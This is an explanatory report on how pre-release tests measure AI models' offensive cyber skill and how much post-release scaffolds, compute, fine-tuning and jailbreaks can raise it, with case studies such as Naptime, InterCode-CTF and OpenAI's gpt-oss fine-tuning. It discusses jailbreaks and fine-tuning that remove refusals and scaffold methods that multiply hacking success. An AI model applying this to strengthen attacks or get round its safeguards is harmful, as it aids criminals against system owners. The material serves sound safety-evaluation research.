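# How much offensive cyber skill is unlocked after an AI model's release, and what safety margin evaluators should add

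## What a pre-release cyber test measures and what can change afterwards

Before releasing a large AI model, developers test how well it can attack computer systems, and government institutes run their own tests. They do this because a model that can find a software flaw and write a working attack can do so for a criminal as readily as for an engineer who wants to repair the flaw. Testers use the prompts, tools and computing budget they have at the time. After release, many more people work with the model, and some get stronger results from it than the testers did. Researchers disagree about how much stronger. Evaluators need to estimate this difference to decide how far below a danger threshold a model should score before anyone calls it safe to release.

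### How a test runs

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, a program that lets it act as an agent by running its commands and managing its memory. The scaffold sends the model a description of the target, and the model writes a command, such as one that lists the services running on a server. The scaffold runs the command on a computer with hacking tools and sends back the output, and the model writes its next command. This repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget. Long attempts produce more text than a model can take in at once, so many scaffolds replace the older turns with a summary that the model writes, a technique called compaction.

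Testers use two main kinds of target. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a hacking exercise in which the agent must find a hidden string, the flag, to prove it succeeded. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent must chain many attack steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses both. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes AISI's suite of 71 CTFs, which cover skills such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code). Each model gets five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and the cap on them, called the token budget, serves as a measure of the computation spent.

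AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network in which the attacker already has a foothold. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the attack has 32 steps, a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and models get up to 100 million tokens. Testers score each capture-the-flag (CTF) attempt as one or zero and average the scores over attempts and tasks. On a range, they also count the steps completed.

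An invented task shows how much these choices can affect a test's result. A small online shop runs on a server, and the flag is in a file only the administrator can open. The attacker has to find a forgotten backup of the shop's source code, notice in it that the password-reset codes depend only on the time of day, write a script that guesses the administrator's code, then log in and open the file. This takes a skilled person three hours. Suppose a model, properly set up, succeeds in one attempt out of three and uses about six million tokens when it succeeds.

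The test setup and scoring can change a model's result without any change in its skill. If the scaffold shows only the first hundred lines of any output and the backup appears on line 140, the model fails because it never receives that line. If the scaffold shows the full output but stops every command after three minutes, the model still fails, because the guessing script needs ten. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, every attempt ends before the login. Even with a generous cap, a single attempt will probably fail, but five attempts give the model almost a nine in ten chance of at least one success. (Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.) Scoring can also hide skill, because an agent that logs in as administrator and then opens the wrong file gets the same zero as one that never found the server.

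The elicitation guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, list truncated instructions, wrong token limits and overly strict sandboxes among "spurious" failures, meaning failures that are unrelated to underlying ability and that a small fix removes. METR says it classified failures using experience and informed guesses rather than an experiment. Chance also affects results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, found high variance between runs, so one or two attempts are weak evidence of a model's ability.

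A low token cap can be reasonable. AISI keeps one of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time, because a fixed cap makes old and new models comparable, and it acknowledges that the cap understates what the newest models can do. A cap becomes a problem when readers cannot tell what it was. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on their seven benchmarks, not all of them cyber, and 42 of the sources gave no token budget.

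### Four sources of later gains

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do on a task, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budget or further training. Its purpose, according to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, is to avoid underestimating what models can do. The related term post-training enhancement covers any improvement made after a model's main training run. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts these enhancements into tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several candidate solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. For cyber tests, it is more useful to sort them by what an attacker has to change, which gives four sources of improvement.

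**Prompts and tools.** A one-line hint ("look for backup files") or a better reverse-engineering tool can get an agent past the point where it was stuck. Such improvements are inexpensive, and anyone can copy them.

**Scaffold design.** Scaffolds differ in how they store notes, recover from a crashed command or divide work among several copies of a model. METR built four scaffolds in its early experiments. The most elaborate generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a separately trained model rated highest.

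An attacker can use **more computation** by letting one attempt run longer or by making more attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports a trial, run with the security company Irregular, in which about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average. Counting on many attempts assumes that each can start afresh, but an attacker cannot simply reset and retry in a stateful environment, where the target remembers earlier attempts.

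**Fine-tuning** is further training on a much smaller set of examples, such as records of successful attacks. It requires the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a developer's fine-tuning service. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the enhancements they surveyed typically take less than 1% of the computing used in the original training run.

These sources of improvement overlap. METR's eight-action scaffold combined a cleverer design, more computation and a fine-tuned model. An improvement credited entirely to the scaffold may therefore come partly from extra computation, and adding up gains from separate studies risks counting the same gain twice.

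Who can use the four sources depends on the kind of release. Customers who use a model through its developer's servers can change prompts, tools, scaffold and budget, but the developer can still withdraw the model. Once the weights are public or stolen, anyone with the hardware can use all four sources permanently. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that an open model may become much more dangerous as scaffolding and post-training methods improve, and that no developer can match the efforts of the entire machine-learning research community when it tests.

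### Refusals and new checkpoints are something else

Developers train models to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak (a prompt that gets round this training) or a little fine-tuning makes the model comply. Both give the attacker access to hacking skills the model already had rather than teaching it new ones, which is why METR counts refusals among the spurious failures that testers should fix before they record a score.

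A model that refuses more cyber requests can also be more skilled at attacks once its safeguards are off. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, which makes Astra the safer of the two by that measure. AISI tested both with their cyber safeguards disabled on Zero Energy, a simulated enterprise network with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra solved the range in every completed run and Sol never did. Jailbreaking Astra would therefore have helped an attacker a great deal on that network, while jailbreaking Sol would have given them nothing, or at least nothing that AISI's set-up could bring out. A test that leaves refusals switched on measures refusal and skill together, so a later jailbreak looks like a large increase in skill.

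A checkpoint is one saved version of a model, and a developer may test or release several under the same name. The first checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, though a first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck. A reader who saw only the name would attribute the gain to better elicitation, when the model itself had changed. A pre-release result covers only the checkpoint that was tested, so a developer who ships a later one needs a new test.

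### Lower bounds, gaps and margins

A model that passes a test can do the task, but one that fails might have passed with a different scaffold, a larger budget or more attempts, so a score is a lower bound on ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the full gap, because there is always some scaffold that no one has tried. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that if the success rate is still rising when the token budget runs out, the reported score is below the model's maximum. If the success rate levels off, the model may have reached its limit, but a poor scaffold can also cause this.

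A test score is a lower bound only on a model's skill at similar tasks under the same conditions, and even then it can be too high. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so a measured 30% may be an overestimate. A model may also score higher because it saw the solution during training, and METR warns that testers who wrongly excuse real failures as spurious will overestimate ability. The score is not a lower bound on real-world harm. When AISI reported the first Mythos Preview results, it noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests must include such defenders.

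This is a problem for what evaluators call a rule-out argument, the claim that a model is safe to release because tests show it lacks a dangerous ability. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model crosses the "Critical" cyber threshold if, among other things, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below that threshold, but in August 2026 it wrote of its next model, Astra, that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". A company can say this even if no one has shown that the model crosses the threshold, because a rule-out argument requires evidence that the ability is absent, and a lower bound on ability is not enough evidence by itself.

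The usual remedy is a safety margin, which METR proposed for such tests in 2024. The margin is a gap between the measured result and the danger threshold that allows for later gains and measurement error. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at 50% success on expert-level tasks and the margin at 20 points. A model that scores 35% is below the threshold, but the developer cannot treat it as safe because the score plus the margin is 55%. The method therefore depends on setting the margin correctly.

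### Units of measurement

Researchers report later gains in four units, and the choice of unit affects how large a gain looks. To illustrate what a bigger token budget might do, AISI and Irregular imagined a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Its success rate rises by 25 percentage points, or sixfold, while its failure rate falls by only about a quarter, from 95% to 70%. An attacker who can retry freely would need three or four attempts per success on average instead of twenty, but an attacker who gets one chance would still probably fail.

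Ratios also depend heavily on the starting score, since a model at 5% can improve sixfold while a model at 60% cannot double. McFadyen and colleagues' results show the same effect on a smaller scale. When they let models submit repeated answers, scores rose by about 14 points on both a medical and a software benchmark, but the ratio of new to old scores was 1.40 for medicine and 1.27 for software because the software scores began higher.

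A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. To estimate it, evaluators time experts on a set of tasks (or ask experts to guess how long they take), fit a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and find where the curve crosses the chosen rate. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. When AISI raised the budget for one recent model from 2.5 to 50 million tokens, its horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Horizons can change this much partly because, where success falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in the curve moves the crossing point to a much longer task length.

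The compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues introduced, expresses an enhancement as extra training. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would have needed an estimated C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, outperformed GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. But a calculator helps with arithmetic, whereas extra training tends to improve performance on all kinds of tasks, so a gain of 20 on one benchmark gives no direct estimate of the gain in hacking.

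## The case for small gains once a model is well trained

One view is that attackers can add little to a model after release if its developer trained it well. A language model fresh from its main training run contains a lot of knowledge about computers but is bad at using them. It continues text, so a request to find an open port may produce something like a forum thread about open ports. Developers turn this nearly useless agent into a useful one by training it to follow instructions, call tools, read error messages and keep working over many steps. They have a commercial reason to do a lot of this training, because customers pay for agents that write and run software. Much of hacking requires the same skills, such as reading code, running commands and trying something else when an attempt fails. By the time an attacker gets the model, its developer has probably spent far more on these skills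 than the attacker can. A scaffold that forces a plan before each action helps a model that would otherwise act without one, but it does little for a model that already plans.

If this is right, a developer's own post-training should raise scores much more than outside scaffold work does. Elaborate commercial scaffolds should hardly beat a plain loop. Even the developer should struggle to get much more hacking skill out of a finished model by training it further. Researchers have tested all three predictions, but they tested only the last one mainly on cyber tasks.

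The view does not imply that scaffolds are unimportant, only that a competent set-up already gets most of what the model can do.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR measured how much of GPT-4's skill as an agent came from OpenAI's post-training and how much METR could add itself. The models are long obsolete, but the study separates these two effects, which most test results combine.

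METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to solve programming puzzles, repair faulty servers, build small web services, estimate quantities and answer hard science questions with the help of the web. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per attempt, which it intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use. Success rates had stopped rising by that point.

In the first half of the experiment, METR changed the model and kept the scaffold basic, with tools only for running Bash and Python commands. It started with the raw pretrained GPT-4, with a short demonstration of agent behavior in its prompt, then used the first version OpenAI released, and then the June 2023 update. In the second half, METR kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three steps. It first adopted OpenAI's own chat and tool-calling format, then added tools for browsing, file editing, images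 and structured reasoning, and finally used the eight-action scaffold, whose rating model METR trained on 8,947 human ratings.

OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%, and METR's scaffold work raised it further to 38%. METR noted that OpenAI's gain was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's own gain was roughly a third as large. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to increase an agent's abilities dramatically once someone has competently fine-tuned the model for agency.

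The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, but each score had an error of about six points either way. A rough calculation that treats the scores as independent puts the true gain between zero and 16 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a scaffold gain as large as OpenAI's 26 points (METR's figure before rounding), but poor evidence that the gain was negligible.

METR listed reasons why its estimates might be too high. It had chosen tasks it expected to be moderately difficult for these agents, and from some task families it kept only tasks that a GPT-4 Turbo agent had completed at least once. Such tasks exaggerate differences between agents of about that strength. METR had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% was probably too low. This second reason affects only the estimate of OpenAI's contribution. If better prompting had brought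 the raw model to 15%, OpenAI's contribution would have been smaller, and METR's 8 points larger by comparison.

Other reasons suggested that larger gains were possible. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered a limited kind of training, and full access to the weights might have given substantially stronger results. METR also did not try some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. Its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where there may have been more left to gain because OpenAI had presumably trained GPT-4 hardest on ordinary work. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

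This last reason matters most for cyber tests, because only two of the 195 tasks were cyber tasks. Both came from the training site HackTheBox, which rated them "Very Easy". Together they carried 2% of the weight in the final score, so an agent that went from always failing both to always solving both would have gained only about two points. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. Applying the result to hacking therefore assumes that hacking responds to scaffold work the way general computer work does, but later studies found large gains on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking exercises.

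The standard for competent training also rises over time. In early 2024 the June version of GPT-4 seemed to meet it. Later that year OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and this kind of post-training brought large further gains. METR's experiment could not have detected that potential, because nobody outside the leading developers knew how to unlock it. The result is therefore evidence of what outsiders could add with the techniques of the day. It is much weaker evidence of what someone could do with the same weights and next year's training methods, which is what matters when thieves steal a model or a developer publishes one.

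### Commercial scaffolds against a plain loop

METR uses general-purpose scaffolds for its time-horizon measurements. By 2026 their obvious competitors were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell and have each tuned to their own models. If scaffold design still unlocked much capability, these agents should outperform METR's scaffolds.

In February 2026 METR compared two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with two products, Codex and Claude Code. ReAct is about as simple as a scaffold can be. The model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the winning proposal. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better file editor. Claude Code is also a loop, but it can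 start helper agents to search files or plan. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list.

METR had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in the Triframe scaffold. It then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. When either product did much worse than METR's scaffold on a task, a researcher read the transcripts to check whether METR's own wrapper was the cause, and re-scored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of a stray space or line break. METR also checked the runs for cheating.

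METR compared each pair of scaffolds with a bootstrap, resampling its data many times and recalculating both time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

Raising the token budget barely changed the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR first gave it 8 million tokens per attempt, and its results had not clearly levelled off at that point, so a low budget might have held it back. METR then ran it again with 32 million. Other factors might still have limited the products' results. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for Codex, might do better in Codex than plain GPT-5, though METR's researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon. Extra prompting against giving up early might also have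 helped moderately.

An earlier test points in the same direction. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes in its own scaffold and estimated less than an hour in Codex, although the two runs did not use exactly the same tasks. Scaffold choice could thus cut this model's time horizon by more than half, while no scaffold that METR tried gave it a comparable boost. Similarly, in the GPT-4 experiment, the popular open-source agents AutoGPT and LangChain's ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold. METR also allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest benefit beyond 5 million, although AISI has found continued gains from bigger token budgets on cyber tasks.

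Some people found this hard to believe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, complained that METR's scaffold was "almost certainly worse" than Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart had therefore understated the best available systems since those products came out. The post argued that much of the practical progress in AI programming during 2025 had come from better scaffolds rather than better models. It also assumed that METR had never tested the products. A reader pointed out that it had, and a METR employee confirmed this and added that METR had also tested other scaffolds from the research literature. The authors corrected the post and called the result "really surprising". Another commenter asked why METR's tasks should be so insensitive to the choice of scaffold when Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, seemed to show large differences.

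METR attributes the tie to how people use Claude Code and Codex. Programmers check on the model from time to time, answer its questions and correct its course, but METR's tasks allow no human help. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help when there was no user, and in one run Opus 4.5 followed its four-step plan to the end and submitted a poor solution instead of starting again. This explanation limits what the tie implies about misuse, because a criminal can guide the model just as a programmer can, and METR did not measure how much more a person gets done with a model in Claude Code than in ReAct.

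A tie between good scaffolds also doesn't show that both are near the model's limit, because they could both be missing the same thing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures before they run the main test. Preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The remaining gain is small after this work, and an evaluator who skips the work should expect a larger one.

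Repeating the comparison with current models would be useful, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. It issued that warning in May 2026, prompted by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators can therefore no longer use these tasks to tell whether one good scaffold is better than another for the models that worry them most.

### Do better models need less help?

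If the argument from training is right, scaffolds should also matter less as models improve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered that prediction in advance and tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. Tasks from GAIA made up a fifth of the weight in METR's 2024 suite. The study ran five models with three scaffolds: a plain ReAct loop, one that writes a full plan before acting, and one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

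GPT-5.5's results fit the argument, with gaps of only 4 to 6 points between its best and worst scaffolds. But Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap of 14 points on the harder tasks, or 28 after Starace excluded attempts spoiled by a software defect. That was the largest effect in the study, and it occurred in the most capable of the three Anthropic models. Starace concluded that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve".

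Two features of the design make the 28 points hard to interpret. The plain loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to control costs. A scaffold that makes the model plan may partly make up for the missing reasoning, and an attacker would leave reasoning on. Still, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 differed under the same conditions, so a small gap found with one developer's model may not hold for another's.

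### OpenAI's attempt to maximise gpt-oss's hacking skill

Most of this evidence concerns scaffolds and general tasks. The most direct test on cyber tasks came in August 2025, when OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss model as a capable attacker might and measured the result before publishing the weights. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

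They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. They used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school level upwards, and gave the model a terminal with hacking tools and a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test, along with five small cyber ranges.

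The training seemed to help slightly on the professional challenges, but the scores stayed within the original model's margin of error. On the cyber ranges, every model scored zero unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's gpt-oss model card, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below OpenAI's o3 on the professional challenges. OpenAI had judged o3 well below "High", the lower of the two danger thresholds in its safety framework, and this comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

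Wallace and colleagues then tried other ways to raise the score. They fine-tuned gpt-oss on records of successful attacks by a precursor of o3. They also had the model propose several next steps at each point and choose among them, much as METR's 2024 scaffold did. None of the additional methods raised the score by more than four percentage points.

Their explanation is close to the general argument for small gains. The same kind of fine-tuning had worked better in biology, mostly because it removed refusals and improved the model's use of a browser. In the cyber tests, gpt-oss had never refused even before fine-tuning, and browsing hardly mattered because the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in 4%. Most failures came from general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits, wasting hours on slow commands, making errors in tool calls or dropping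 a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss at length to avoid such mistakes, so training on a few hundred hacking exercises added little.

Retrying was the one route that might have taken gpt-oss much further. Wallace and colleagues estimated how many attempts per challenge it would need to reach 75% on the professional set, using the formula

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

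where p is the chance of success in a single attempt and α allows for the fact that a model tends to repeat its mistakes. With α equal to 1 the attempts are independent, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt would reach 75% after 14 attempts. With α at 0.5 the same model would need more than 170. (These values only illustrate the formula.) For gpt-oss the fitted curve gave 367 attempts.

A well-resourced attacker could make 367 attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably get the attacker detected. The estimate is also rough, and Wallace and colleagues describe the method as naive. The formula assumes that success approaches 100% with enough attempts. If gpt-oss could never solve some of the challenges, 367 would be too low.

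### How far the gpt-oss result reaches

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum. Their training set was small, and it contained many cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were basic, although other researchers had improved results by having one agent delegate to others. The ranges gave no credit for partial progress.

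Outside reviewers saw the method before release, within narrow limits. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI said it had adopted 9, including all four that METR considered urgent for elicitation. The review also left out actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed. METR's example was a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights. A security company could likewise retrain the model to improve its hacking skill and publish the weights, which criminals could then use without paying for the training.

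OpenAI turned down reviewers' recommendation to apply best-of-N scaffolding, which generates several candidates and keeps the best, to all its evaluations. It replied that it had partly tested this elsewhere and expected limited additional gains. Yet the same model card includes a warning that better scaffolding or elicitation "could substantially increase observed performance". If a developer doesn't look for gains everywhere because it expects them to be small, it will tend to keep reporting small gains.

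The larger limit is the strength of the model. In August 2025 OpenAI considered all its models clearly below the High threshold for cyber. By its later account, it first treated a model as High in February 2026. That September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, the upper threshold. Skill was also rising fast in outside tests by then. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on its CyScenarioBench of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for Astra. An error of several points in the estimated gain would not have changed gpt-oss's rating when it came out, but it could change the rating of a model just below a threshold.

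Stronger models may also respond differently to specialised training. gpt-oss failed mostly because it was clumsy as an agent, and hacking exercises did not fix that. A model that manages its time and tools well is more likely to fail for lack of hacking skill, which cyber training can supply. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a cyber-trained model that the company released to vetted customers in November 2026. The model found 40.3% of the flaws in a new test on web applications without their source code, against 32.0% for the standard Astra, according to OpenAI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). Some of that difference could come from fewer refusals. The full difference of 8.3 points is about the size of METR's scaffold gain in 2024 and twice the largest gain that the additional methods gave gpt-oss.

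## The case for large gains from better scaffolds

In 2024, two outside teams each took a published hacking test on which language models had scored badly and came close to full marks. They did this by rebuilding the set-up around the models, without training a model. Both concluded that the original tests had missed much of what the models could already do.

This history supports a pessimistic view of pre-release tests. The original testers were competent, but they could not tell from the low scores that a better set-up would multiply them. A developer testing a new model today is in the same position, and after release a single user who finds a better scaffold can share it with everyone else.

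Better scaffolds may also help more with hacking than with general computer tasks. An attacker often needs exact facts, such as how many bytes fit into a block of memory before they spill into the next one. A model that only reads the code may get this number wrong, while a debugger (a tool that pauses a program and shows its memory) gives the right one. Success is also easy to check because the program crashes or the flag appears, so a scaffold can discard failed attempts without human help.

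METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex had no advantage over its own scaffolds doesn't refute this view, because METR compared good scaffolds with one another. The worry is that testers unknowingly publish results from bad ones.

Published re-tests are biased toward large gains, though, because researchers have more reason to publish a re-test that doubles a score than one that changes nothing. The published gains also combine the effects of better scaffolds with those of extra attempts, newer models and repairs to the tests.

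### Project Naptime, 2024

In early 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included small C++ programs with memory errors. The model received a program's whole source file and had to reply with an input that would trigger the error. It could not run the program or write out any reasoning, and it had to give a single answer in a fixed format. Few human experts would do well under these conditions.

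Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, built a scaffold called Naptime that let a model browse the code, run Python scripts, step through the program in a debugger and submit candidate answers to an automatic checker. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps. The top score rose from 5% to 100% on tests of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. It rose from 24% to 76% on a second set of tests, called advanced memory corruption.

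Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt many times, so the effect of the scaffold can be separated from the effect of extra attempts. On buffer overflows, most of the gain came from the scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% on one attempt and 20% on twenty with the original prompt, compared with 71% on one attempt and 100% on ten with Naptime.

The second result is much weaker than it looks. The old top score of 24% belonged to another model, and GPT-4 Turbo's published score was 16%. Glazunov and Brand doubled that score to 32% without Naptime by adding a tool that makes memory errors crash a program reliably. With the same tool, Naptime scored 36% on one attempt. The researchers then noticed that many of the test programs contained an easy crash that Meta had not intended, and removed it. On the corrected tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose by 6 points with the scaffold alone, by 6 with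 twenty attempts using the old prompt, and by 29 with both. A likely reason is that the old prompt kept producing similar guesses, while a model with tools could test a different idea on each attempt.

Weaker models gained less on buffer overflows. Over twenty attempts, Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score only from 19% to 21% and that of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash from 1% to 26%. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 2% to 99%. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model needs a certain level of skill before it can handle so many tools. At this low level of skill, better models gained more from a scaffold, the opposite of what the argument from training predicts. Prompts could matter as much as tools. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's mentioned that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 26% to 72%.

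### InterCode-CTF, 2024

The second re-test used InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 exercises from a practice site for high-school students. In the original 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 40 of them. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported a success rate of 95%. The paper came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities.

The original scaffold had held its models back. It allowed ten commands per task, showed the model only its last five commands and their results, and cut each result to 500 characters. Agents sometimes found the flag but ran out of turns before they could submit it. Palisade's scaffold kept the full history, showed up to 3,500 characters per result, allowed 30 turns and came with common hacking tools installed. It also made the model write down its reasoning before each command and put its commands in a format the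 scaffold could always parse. Partway through each attempt, OpenAI's newer o1-preview model wrote a plan for the rest of it.

Some of the rise from 40% to 95% did not come from the scaffold. Palisade dropped 15 tasks, most of which depended on internet resources that were no longer available. GPT-4 in the old scaffold solved 40 of the remaining 85, or 47%. Palisade's agent also got five attempts per task. The newer models account for little of the rise, because GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 in the old scaffold, and replacing o1-preview with GPT-4o as the planner lowered the final score only from 95% to 92%.

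Each row below gives the same model's scores with the old and new set-ups. The memory-corruption row uses the corrected tests, and both set-ups include the crash tool.

| Test and model | Old set-up, one attempt | Old set-up, repeated | New scaffold, one attempt | New scaffold, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 2% | 20% (20 attempts) | 71% | 100% (10 attempts) |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 32% (20 attempts) | 32% | 55% (20 attempts) |
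| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 30% | 50% (10 attempts) | not reported | 92% (5 attempts) |

On InterCode-CTF, the new scaffold thus beat the old one by 42 points with half as many attempts. No single feature explains the gain. When Turtayev and colleagues removed one improvement at a time, the score never fell below 85%, and the largest loss came from going back to the old way of parsing commands. A more elaborate scaffold that explored several branches of a solution in parallel did no better than the simple one, and an earlier agent with purpose-built interactive tools had solved only 72 of the 100 tasks.

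Both sides of the debate can therefore cite this result. A published score was about half of what the same generation of models could reach after five weeks of ordinary engineering. But that engineering mostly removed the kind of obstacles METR calls spurious failures, and the final scaffold was a plain loop. A tester who had started from a similar loop would have gained little from further work.

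The models may also have remembered some answers. Palisade told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and the agent got nine right, though seven of those tasks were easy enough to solve in a turn or two. Turtayev and colleagues suspect that the training data contained part of the benchmark. This would inflate both the old and the new scores, but perhaps not equally.

### Palisade's open competitions, 2025

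Palisade then let others compete with its own scaffold to find out how far it fell short. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two events held with the training company Hack The Box in March 2025.

The first, AI vs. Humans, offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge, and six of those were AI teams. Palisade also ran two agents of its own, and had set the difficulty so that its scaffold from the InterCode work would solve about half the challenges. That scaffold solved 14 of the 20. Four other agents solved 19, and the best of them came 20th overall.

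The four entries took very different amounts of effort. CAI, from a security start-up, had taken about 500 developer-hours. Imperturbable, a lone entrant, spent 17 hours, mostly on adjusting prompts for two existing agents. Palisade's second entry was just Claude Code with a prompt about CTFs. Since each missed only one challenge, the event could not show whether CAI's extra development time had improved its performance. The gap between 14 and 19 also doesn't measure the effect of scaffolds alone, because Claude Code normally runs Anthropic's models and Palisade's older scaffold had used OpenAI's.

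A week later, four agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a larger competition with 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges. Claude Code, which had solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the first event, solved 5, and Palisade's older scaffold solved 2. Petrov and Volkov explain that Palisade had not built its set-up to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. The first event had only cryptography and reverse-engineering tasks, which an agent could finish on its own computer.

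That explains only part of the drop. About 20 of the 62 challenges needed no outside machine, and Claude Code solved at most 5 of them, so those challenges were probably harder as well. Still, an evaluator who had seen only Palisade's entries would have badly underestimated what agents could do in that competition, because a scaffold that does very well on one kind of task can lack something basic that another kind requires.

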